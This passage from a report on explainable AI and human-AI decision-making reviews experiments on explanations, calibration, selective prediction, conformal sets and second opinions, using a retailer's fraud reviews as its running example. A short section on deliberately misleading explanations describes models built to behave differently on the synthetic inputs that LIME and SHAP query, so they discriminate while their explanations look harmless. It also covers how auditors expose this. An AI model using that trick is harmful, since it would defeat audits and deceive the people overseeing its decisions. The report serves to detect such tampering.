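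The remedy is to request all the short counterfactuals and check each one. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) discusses offering a varied set to the people affected, who can then pick out what fits their circumstances. The set also shows whether one innocent explanation is enough, as it is in the casino example. Another system might stop flagging the payment only if *both* facts changed, so accounting for the holiday would not be enough. Shapley shares calculated for the decision itself would be one half for each input in both systems, so the reviewer couldn't use them to tell the systems apart.

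### Causes and prejudices

A faithful explanation can still mislead people who take the reasons behind a score as actual causes of fraud, as the insurer's fraud experts did. At the retailer, a reviewer who made this mistake might ask the customer to order again over a domestic connection. The score would fall from 40% to 12.5%, but if a thief has the card, the payment is still fraudulent. A reviewer who writes "this is fraud because the connection is foreign" instead of "the score is high because the connection is foreign" is making this mistake. Rerunning the model can test only the second statement, so testing the first takes evidence from outside the model, such as the cardholder's answer.

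People also tend to accept an explanation that fits what they already believe. Martens and colleagues give the example of a doctor who follows flawed advice because the explanation does not conflict with the doctor's own view. A reviewer who distrusts foreign customers may see "foreign connection", consider the case settled and never open the help-desk notes.

Many organisations would not catch this, because they judge explanations by whether experts agree with them. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, more than had used any other check. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) describes a trial at a large financial institution, whose experts found that a new method's attributions made sense in 913 of 1,000 cases. LIME often gave one input the opposite sign from what they expected. The experts may well have been right about fraud,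 but to find out whether the model used the input as they expected, someone would have had to change the input and rerun the model.

To test whether reviewers check explanations against the facts, the retailer could give them old payments and attach some of the explanations to the wrong cases. Reviewers who find these as convincing as the real ones are not checking. The retailer could also ask reviewers, before they see the explanation, to write down what they would look up. It could then compare how often they refuse foreign and domestic customers whose payments have the same score. A higher refusal rate for foreign customers, with no more confirmed fraud among them, would point to prejudice.

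### Deliberately misleading explanations

Anyone who can choose which explanation to give can leave out the ones they want to hide. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. The bank doesn't mention that being a man would also have been enough. Its explanation is true, so checking it won't expose the omission. An auditor has to rerun the model with only the gender changed, and do this for many applicants. If the model uses a stand-in for gender, the auditor must change that too.

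Someone can also build a model to deceive the explanation method. Sarpong and Commey describe research on this weakness in LIME and a widely used version of SHAP. Both methods query the model with artificial combinations of inputs that rarely occur in real cases. A model that behaves differently on these combinations can discriminate against real applicants while its explanations look harmless. An auditor can expose this by submitting realistic pairs of applications that differ only in the suspect input, through the same channel as ordinary applications, and by comparing real decisions across groups.

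A barely visible change to an image can drastically alter the heatmap that explains the model's output, while leaving the output almost the same. A useful test is to generate heatmaps for several slightly altered copies of the image and compare them. Large differences show that the explanation is fragile, but not whether anyone tampered with it. An organisation that receives only finished explanations from a supplier can't carry out any of these tests, so it should insist on the right to run the model itself.

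### Using a model that people can read

Many of these difficulties come from explaining a model with a second program. Experts interviewed for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) complained that this replaces one black box with another. An interpretable model avoids the problem because the reviewer can read the model itself. If the retailer's model used only the address and the connection, it would fit in a small table:

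| | Domestic connection | Foreign connection |
|---|---|---|
| Usual address | 6.25% | 15% |
| New address | 12.5% | 40% |

The reviewer whose customer has moved can read off 15% without dividing the score into shares or choosing between LIME and SHAP. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible. One of them, Cynthia Rudin, is a prominent advocate of such models.

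One objection to readable models is that they make more errors. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) sums up a decade of credit-scoring comparisons in which combinations of decision trees beat logistic regression, a simpler formula, by a margin that is "material but not overwhelming". If a readable model missed three more frauds in every 1,000 payments of $200, the retailer would lose another $1,800, at $600 per fraud. To make up for that loss, reviewers using the readable model would have to save at least 12 more honest customers from a refusal, at $160 each. A trial of both models with real reviewers would show whether they do.

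The other reply is that language models and many other modern systems have no known interpretable equivalent, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. A firm that screens photographed identity cards can't replace its model with four cells. Where the data are a table of named inputs, though, the retailer should build a readable model first and adopt a complex one only if the saving is large enough to justify the extra checks. Its reviewers will still need the help-desk notes with a readable model, because it also has no record that the customer has moved.

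## What experiments show about catching errors with explanations

In experiments, explanations have improved people's decisions only slightly on average, although a reviewer who checks explanations against the facts should catch errors that others miss. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories, with or without a model's help.

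Haag expresses each effect in standard deviations to combine studies of different tasks. People who saw a model's output with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help. They did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw the output alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, with 7,706 participants). If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these gains are about five points and just under one point.

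To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment has to compare people who see the model's output and the explanation with people who see only the output. If a hospital introduces a model with heatmaps and its doctors then do better, the improvement may come entirely from the model's outputs.

Even the gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is greater when, for example, researchers don't say how they assigned people to groups or when they drop many participants afterwards. The average gain was 0.28 in high-risk studies but only 0.05 in low-risk studies, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

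The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions did best (0.11), followed by similar examples (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02), but differences this small could easily arise by chance. Haag concludes that type alone does not systematically affect performance. The evidence may be too weak to support this, because the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, which is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

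Effects can also be larger in particular settings even when the average is near zero. Five unusual estimates accounted for most of the variation between studies beyond what chance would explain. Haag measures overall accuracy, which can rise even when people catch fewer of the model's errors.

### Following correct outputs and overruling wrong ones

In a yes-or-no decision, a person who has seen the model's output can be right in two ways:

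accuracy = (share of outputs that are correct × rate of following them) + (share that are wrong × rate of overruling them)

A recent experiment shows why the two rates need separate scores. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying used cars whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. A language model had already given a verdict on each listing, and 75% of its verdicts were correct. One group saw only the overall verdict. Another also saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical specifications alone, with a written explanation of each verdict.

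| | Correct verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts overruled | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Three-quarters of the verdicts were correct, so accuracy in the first row is 0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 61.8%. Accuracy was five points higher in the second group, although its members caught fewer errors, because following one percent more of the correct verdicts adds three times as much to accuracy as overruling one percent fewer of the wrong ones takes away. Accepting every verdict would have given 75% accuracy, better than either group.

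Per 100 listings, the second group followed about seven more correct verdicts but caught two fewer errors. This is a net loss if an uncaught error costs more than about three and a half times as much as a needless override. For the online merchant, missing a fraud costs 3.75 times as much as blocking a genuine customer. If its analysts changed in the same way when a model called payments genuine, they would be more accurate, but the merchant would lose slightly more money.

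Mishra and colleagues used two further groups to measure the effect of each addition on its own. Explanations raised the share of correct verdicts that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong verdicts they overruled went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could be chance. Showing the separate verdicts had a similar effect on how often participants followed correct verdicts, but it also significantly reduced the share of wrong ones they overruled, from 41.9% to 35.8%.

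That reduction came entirely from listings where the model reached the same verdict from the photographs as from the specifications. On those listings, people who could see the agreement overruled 25.0% of wrong verdicts, against 37.5% for those who could not. People took the agreement as confirmation, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that the model was right 75% of the time whether its verdicts agreed or not. When the two verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change what people did.

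The pool contained only eight wrong verdicts of each kind, so the exact percentages could change with other cars. The experiment also can't show what people would do if disagreement really were a warning sign, as it may be in some systems.

### Factory workers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest success for explanations, in a test of people doing their own kind of work. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. Every worker saw a reference image of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some randomly chosen workers also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be.

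In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. They saw a similar score, again with or without a heatmap.

| | Correct outputs followed | Wrong outputs overruled | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 88.6% |
| Workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 79.1% |
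| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and accuracy on images without one, so the two kinds of image count equally even though one is rarer.

The workers with heatmaps did better at both tasks. They were no slower, at about five seconds an image, and 73% of them beat the model alone. They found 93% of the defective boards, while workers with only the score found 82%. The model flagged 26 of the 28 defects, so most of that improvement must have come from workers accepting correct alarms that they would otherwise have dismissed.

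The radiologists with heatmaps were more accurate overall, but they overruled fewer of the wrong outputs. Their gain came from raising fewer false alarms. Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, but those with heatmaps reported a lesion in about 23% of healthy X-rays, compared with about 32% for those without. Senoner and colleagues credit the improvement in both experiments to people following more correct outputs and overruling more wrong ones, but the radiologists only followed more correct ones.

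The results for wrong outputs also depend on very few images. Senoner and colleagues report detection rates for the model which imply that it was wrong about five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. With a heatmap, workers followed an average of ten more correct outputs and caught half an error more. Radiologists followed an average of four more correct outputs but caught a third of an error fewer. This drop in errors caught may well be due to chance, and a different five X-rays could have reversed it.

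One likely reason for the contrast is that a worker could compare the highlighted spot with the same spot on the reference image. If the component was there and looked right, the alarm was false. A radiologist who looks closely at a highlighted patch of lung may still not know whether it is a lesion.

Senoner and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in which explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. They suggest that its participants trusted the AI less because they had seen systematically biased models as well as sound ones. But organisations sometimes use biased models without knowing it, so the smaller figure may be a better guide for them than the larger one.

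### Fraud analysts

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* found no measurable benefit from explanations. Three fraud analysts at an online merchant reviewed 500 real past payments in each of seven conditions. In the first they saw only the payment data, and in the second they also saw the model's score. The other five conditions added a list of six inputs that supposedly explained the score. Three of these lists came from real attribution methods: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees. The fourth list named random inputs, and the fifth named irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

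| | Revenue lost (regret) | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% |
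| With irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% |

The score alone made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding a real explanation did not significantly change regret, accuracy or either error rate, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. But the explanations made them more confident. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, compared with 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME.

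Random and irrelevant explanations did not raise the analysts' confidence, so the analysts could evidently tell them from real ones. Yet they decided about as well with random explanations as with SHAP. If a manager had asked them which explanations were good, their answer would have been sensible but would not have shown whether any of the explanations improved decisions.

The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of explanations on this task. About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, so each condition contained only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught about half of them with the score alone and 39% with LIME, a difference of eight frauds, which could be chance or a real drop in detection. The order of the conditions may also have affected the results. SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw, and the random and irrelevant ones came last, when the analysts had more practice and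 had perhaps learned to ignore the explanations.

The analysts see only payments for which the model's score is inconclusive, so the score is not a recommendation to accept or refuse. The experiment can therefore measure how often analysts decided correctly, but not how often they overruled a wrong output.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, an earlier experiment with the same three analysts, their accuracy was 62.0% with only the payment data, 51.0% with the score but no explanation, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with the three real explanations. The explanations therefore at most recovered part of the accuracy lost by showing the score. The improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, although the researchers who ran the later experiment describe it as if it were.

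The two experiments differed mainly in the payments they used. In the earlier one, half of the payments were fraudulent. Analysts who normally find about one fraud in seven payments will approve too many in such a set, and with the score alone they caught only a quarter of the frauds. With a realistic mix, the score alone raised accuracy by more than five points, so there was no loss for explanations to recover. The later experiment also had more payments in each condition, let analysts escalate a payment as they do at work, and measured the money lost as well as the number of errors. An organisation that pilots explanations on an artificially balanced set of cases could get similarly misleading results to those of the earlier experiment.

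### Explanations that are cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that these results are mixed because an explanation improves individual decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the model's output.

Suppose a model is asked where Albert Einstein was born, answers "Ulm" and highlights an encyclopedia sentence giving his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Now suppose a model calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The model may really have relied on that praise, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted words don't reveal the mistake, so the reader has to read the whole review.

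Fok therefore considers faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. If the model had guessed "Ulm" and a separate program had found the sentence afterwards, the explanation would be unfaithful but just as useful to the reader. But a data scientist who wants to repair a model still needs to know what it relied on.

To support the theory, Fok sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification. The test was demanding, because people with the AI had to do better than both people alone and the AI alone. They did so in all five cases where Fok judged that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also did so with just the AI's output and a confidence score. The pattern is impressive, but Fok already knew the results when classifying the explanations.

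Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) provide a better test in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, because they decided in advance which explanations would be easy to check. People had to find which of four exits a maze led to, helped by a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

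They reasoned that people weigh up three options: solve the maze themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it. A highlighted route should therefore matter most when solving the maze is a lot of work and checking the route is easy. The first experiment, with 340 people, partly confirmed this:

- In small mazes (10 by 10 squares), the route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. They could easily find the exit without it.
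- In medium mazes (25 by 25), it also made no clear difference, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that it would.
- In large mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall.

In another experiment, people saw the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". It contained the same information, but they had to trace it through the maze one step at a time. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who had no explanation. In a version where the highlighting changed colour after the route hit a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

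In a further experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer than when they earned 1 cent. If an AI is wrong one time in five and a check always leads to the right answer, checking is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. Few people would spend half a minute following a route for a fifth of a cent. At work, a reviewer who has to clear a fixed number of payments an hour, and hears nothing about those released by mistake, has similarly little incentive to check.

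However, mazes are an unusually favourable case, because a route either goes through a wall or it doesn't, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer had a visible flaw. When the retailer's model wrongly holds a payment, the explanation may be the same as for a real fraud, such as "new delivery address, foreign connection".

### What an explanation contains and what people use

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) ask how much an explanation could improve a decision, before anyone tests the explanation on people. They imagine a perfect reasoner who knows how often each combination of facts occurs with each outcome and always takes the best action.

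The invented retailer's two-input model shows how this works. One payment in five has a new address, and one in five, independently, has a foreign connection. For a $200 payment, a missed fraud again costs $600 and a blocked customer costs $160.

1. With no information except that 10% of payments are fraudulent, the best policy is to release everything. The expected cost is 0.1 × $600 = $60 per payment.
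2. With both inputs, the perfect reasoner refuses only the payments that have a new address and a foreign connection, 40% of which are fraudulent. Refusing one of these costs 0.6 × $160 = $96 on average, while releasing it costs 0.4 × $600 = $240.
3. Such payments make up 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the total, so the saving is 0.04 × $144 = $5.76 per payment, averaged over all payments.

Nobody can gain more than $5.76 per payment from these two inputs. A SHAP chart can't raise that limit, because a program calculates the chart from the same inputs and model. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that someone who already makes perfect use of the inputs and the output gains nothing from an explanation derived from them. Such explanations can help real people only because people overlook or misjudge some of the information they already have. The customer's note to the help desk does raise the limit,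 because it adds information.

The second step is to estimate how much of this value people already capture. Suppose a perfect reasoner who saw only the reviewers' decisions could save $5.00 per payment. The reviewers would then already be using most of the information, and even an ideal explanation of these inputs could add only 76 cents. The third step is to measure in an experiment how much people gain from the explanation.

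Guo and colleagues applied this method to data from two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. They did this poorly on their own, so they had a lot of room to improve. Heatmaps over the words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar examples raised it by 8. But heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. Much of the improvement therefore probably had little to do with the content of the explanations.

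The other was an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The effects of the explanations ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one. Most explanations contained almost no useful information that was missing from people's own decisions. Guo and colleagues argue that a small trial without explanations would have been enough to predict this.

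The same may be true of the merchant's fraud analysts. The researchers there suspect that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, which would leave little for an explanation to add. Nobody has calculated the remaining value for that task, so this is only a plausible guess.

The method can also show when people fail to use information that an explanation contains. In the maze experiments, for example, the written directions identified every wrong answer, but people made little use of them. If the potential gain is large and the measured gain is small, as in this case, a clearer display or some training may help. If the potential gain is small, the organisation would do better to give its reviewers new facts.

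### How well the verification rule holds

Most of the experiments fit Fok's rule. Highlighted routes and heatmaps of circuit boards pointed to something people could quickly check, and both helped them catch errors. Attributions for fraud scores and written arguments about car prices described how the model had reached its output but did not establish whether the output was right. Neither measurably improved how well people caught errors. Mishra and colleagues interpret their own results the same way, saying that the explanations contained no additional evidence about the car.

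The results for the medium-sized mazes fit the rule less well. Following a highlighted route should have been easier than solving a maze with 625 squares, yet the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. Perhaps it saved too little effort, but if so, the rule needs a threshold for how large the saving must be.

The radiologists' results are harder to reconcile with the rule that explanations help people catch errors when they make checking easier. Heatmaps showed them where to look, which should have made checking easier, but they overruled no more errors than before. This may be because a highlighted patch of lung doesn't show whether the model is right. But if researchers decide that an explanation was hard to check only after it has failed, no result could count against the rule. They could avoid this by measuring how quickly and accurately people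 check an explanation before testing whether it improves decisions.

Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful even if people can't use it to verify the model's output. A general warning that the model is often wrong about a certain kind of case doesn't show whether a particular output is wrong, but it can prompt people to rely on their own knowledge. The warnings about woodpeckers that Cabrera and colleagues tested worked this way. Verifiability is still probably the most dependable way for an explanation to help with a single decision.

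On the hotel reviews, explanations raised accuracy even though they didn't help people verify the model's answers. This doesn't really contradict Fok's theory, which is about people and AI together doing better than either could alone. When a model is much better than people at a task, anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their accuracy. The same explanation would lower their accuracy if the model were worse than they are.

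### Applying the results to a review screen

In interviews after the experiment, the fraud analysts asked for explanations that they could easily compare with other parts of the data, and for a record of how accurate similar explanations had been on past payments. Both could make explanations easier to check. One analyst stopped using the explanations when they didn't make sense, and another double-checked each one, which helps explain why using the explanations took extra time.

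At the retailer, a reviewer can't check a line such as "foreign connection: 16 points". The screen could instead show the country of the connection, the date of the table it came from, the countries from which the customer has ordered before, and any recent messages to the help desk. A reviewer could then see within seconds that the customer has been ordering from Portugal for a month. This would show whether the reason for suspicion still holds, though it wouldn't prove that the payment is genuine.

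The retailer should test the new screen before relying on it. The retailer can use past payments with known outcomes, keep the proportion of fraud realistic, and randomly choose which payments reviewers see with the explanation. Each output must be a recommendation, such as "refuse" or "release", so that reviewers have something to follow or overrule.

Such a test needs more cases than most pilots include. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong outputs that reviewers overrule, the retailer needs nearly 400 wrong outputs in each group. If a quarter of the outputs are wrong, that means about 1,550 payments per group. The retailer needs more if a few reviewers make all the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

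The retailer also shouldn't expect either group to overrule every wrong output, because some honest payments look exactly like frauds. If the retailer assigns the payments at random, these errors should affect both groups about equally, and the difference between their overruling rates will still show the explanation's effect.

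## Confidence scores and second opinions as signs of error

An explanation gives the reasons for an output but not the chance that the output is wrong. A model's confidence score is a direct estimate of that chance. A second opinion from another model or a person can show that an output should be checked.

### Checking a confidence score

The retailer's score is already a measure of confidence. A score of 40% means an estimated 60% chance that the payment is genuine. This helps only if the model is calibrated. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines calibration as events happening about as often as the model predicts, so about 20% of the payments scored 20% should turn out to be fraudulent.

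To check this, data scientists group past payments with similar scores and count the frauds in each group. Suppose they do this for 10,000 payments:

| Average score | Frauds, all payments | Frauds, orders from home | Frauds, orders from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 of 8,000 (5%) | 350 of 7,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| 20% | 300 of 1,500 (20%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| 40% | 200 of 500 (40%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

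The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its higher scores understate the risk of fraud for domestic orders and overstate it for foreign ones. With a threshold of 30%, the system releases all the domestic orders scored 20%, although 25% of them are fraudulent. Releasing one of these orders costs 0.25 × $600 = $150 on average, while refusing it would cost 0.75 × $160 = $120.

Among the 200 foreign orders scored 40%, the team should expect 80 frauds, give or take about 7, so 50 is too few to be explained by chance. As with error rates, a group of only 20 orders would be too small to show much.

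Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If 900 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a model that gives every payment a 9% chance of fraud is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the frauds.

Choosing which subgroups to check is often the hard part. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGrad* that many engineers at Meta struggled to define the groups that mattered. Their method needs only a list of inputs, such as age and country. It searches for combinations of these inputs where the scores are too high or too low, corrects the scores, and repeats until further corrections stop helping on held-out data. In a comparison covering 120 of Meta's models, it reduced overall calibration error for 86% of them, by about half in the median case. It made some models worse, mostly because engineers had set up the training or test data wrongly.

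### Withholding the least certain outputs

In selective prediction, a model answers only when it is confident enough and leaves the other cases to people. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a well-known image recognition result in which a model answered for only 60% of the images and had the right label among its five best guesses for 98% of those images.

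The retailer's readable model, with its four possible scores, shows the trade between coverage and errors. All four scores are below 50%, so "genuine" is always the likelier answer. For 10,000 payments:

| Payments the model settles as genuine | Coverage | Frauds among them | Error rate | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1,000 | 10% | 0 |
| All except those scored 40% | 96% | 840 | 8.75% | 400 |
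| Only those scored 12.5% or less | 80% | 600 | 7.5% | 2,000 |
| Only those scored 6.25% | 64% | 400 | 6.25% | 3,600 |

The retailer's threshold of 30% corresponds to the second row, where reviewers would find one fraud in every 2.5 payments. The next 1,600 payments contain about one fraud in seven, and the 1,600 after that one in eight, so reviewers have to check more payments for each fraud they find. The error rate also stops falling at 6.25%, because the model can't tell the remaining payments apart. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) makes the general point that withholding outputs improves reliability when a system can rank cases by how likely it is to be right about them.

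A guessed threshold can let through too many errors or hold back almost all answers. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) studied systems in which one AI component writes an answer and another scores it. Simple rules, such as releasing an answer after consistently high scores, either let through more than the permitted 5% of errors or released at most 1.3% of the answers. Their method has experts judge a selection of outputs beforehand, then chooses the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping errors within the limit.

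### Routing cases or showing the score

An organisation can use an AI's confidence to decide who handles a case, or show it to a reviewer. The evidence favours the first use. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people judged whether statements were true, with or without seeing an AI's probability. When the AI was very confident, people who saw its probability were right less often than the AI alone, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's probability on those cases added almost nothing.

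The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated that with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy would still give people a substantial share of the statements but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving them all to the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar reached a similar view of assistance after an experiment with radiologists. They concluded that the best design gives a case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by the AI.

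*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that dividing fact-checking cases between people and an AI according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. Showing people the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much, but showing them search results and passages of evidence did not.

Displayed confidence can still be more informative than an explanation. In a small experiment, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), people followed the model more when its confidence was high, and local explanations had no such effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), another experiment, found that explanations made people more confident but no more accurate than showing them the AI's prediction alone. But an explanation may be more informative for a reviewer who can compare it with outside facts,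 such as the customer's move to Portugal.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. In the usual procedure, described by Hullman and colleagues, data scientists take past payments that the model did not learn from, say 999 of them. For each payment, they subtract from 1 the probability the model gave to what really happened, so a fraud that was given a 15% probability gets a score of 0.85. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 950th as a limit. For a new payment, the set includes every possible answer whose score is within that limit. The guarantee holds for any model, provided that the old and new payments are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference, but it no longer holds if fraudsters have since changed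 their habits.

With the retailer's four scores, the limit would typically be 0.875. Payments scored 6.25% get the single answer "genuine", and all others get both answers, meaning "don't know". The sets contain the right answer for 96% of payments, so the guarantee holds, but for only 60% of frauds, because the other 40% score 6.25%. The guarantee is an average over all cases, and Hullman and colleagues warn that people mistake it for a statement about the case in front of them. They also note that a set doesn't show which of its answers is more likely. Experiments in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) still suggest that people can use such sets well.

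### Where confidence fails

A model can be confident about a kind of input that was not in its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that tells cats from dogs and confidently misclassifies an aeroplane because the picture happens to have a feature that separates the two animals. The retailer's first order from Brazil might likewise score 6.25% because it goes to the customer's usual address.

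Separate checks for unfamiliar cases often measure how far a new case lies from the training cases, using the features the model has learned. But a model learns only the features it needs for its training task. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether such a check could pick out pictures of dogs. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features it had learned were much the same for both. For data in a table, the retailer can count how many training payments came from the same country as the new order. That would catch the Brazilian order, but it would miss any kind of novelty that nobody thought to count.

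Changed conditions can raise the error rate without lowering confidence. If fraudsters learn to use domestic connections and customers' usual addresses, their payments will score 6.25% like everyone else's. *When Alpha Breaks* (2026) found a related problem in a model that ranks stocks: uncertainty about each stock helped to identify individual errors, but the combined uncertainty did not reliably reveal periods when the whole model was failing. The system needed another check to decide on which dates to use the model. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that even when a method responds to change, its range of possible values may grow too wide to inform a decision, so the system must be able to decline to answer.

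A model that relies on a shortcut is often confident. The version that treated a missing phone number as a sign of fraud could have looked well calibrated on test payments from the same files. An explanation is a better sign of error than a confidence score in such cases, because it shows which input is suspect.

### Asking a second model

Asking a second model is an easy way to look for errors, because if two models give different answers, at least one is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

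Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent opinions that a panel is worth depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated:

effective votes = number of judges / [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation]

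Nine judges with an average error correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. By the same measure, panels of people were worth between four and six. The panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. If their errors had been independent, almost none of the answers they agreed on would have been wrong.

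A different type of model may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically for judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when one model marks another's work, it passes wrong answers that it would have given itself. Looking for contradictions doesn't help with these errors, since *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that a consistent shared error produces none.

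These are studies of language models, but the retailer has the same problem if it trains two fraud models on the same chargebacks. Neither model would have information about the move to Portugal.

### Asking a person who has not seen the answer

A person is more likely to make different mistakes, provided that the AI's answer doesn't influence them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, describe a simple procedure. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Where people are right with probability *p*, the AI with probability *q*, and their errors are independent:

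accuracy = pq + p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)qp

people per case = 2 − [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The tree calls a second person only when the AI and the first person disagree. If the AI and each person are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the tree is right 89.6% of the time and needs an average of 1.32 people per case. A majority vote of three people, with the third called only to break a tie, would be equally accurate but need 2.32. Correlated errors reduce the gain. In six existing datasets, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote and used 28–44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six.

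Berger, Analytis and colleagues (*Beyond AI advice*, 2026) then compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. They reanalysed ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and fake hotel reviews, with more than 41,000 decisions. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by 4.45 points overall. It needed between 1.20 and 1.49 people per case, compared with one for AI advice. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra labour, and the study did not test how well people with AI advice would do if they had up to 50% more time.

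The tree did better mainly by following correct outputs. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the cases ended as follows:

| | Person with AI advice | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right, and the final answer followed it | 34% | 71% |
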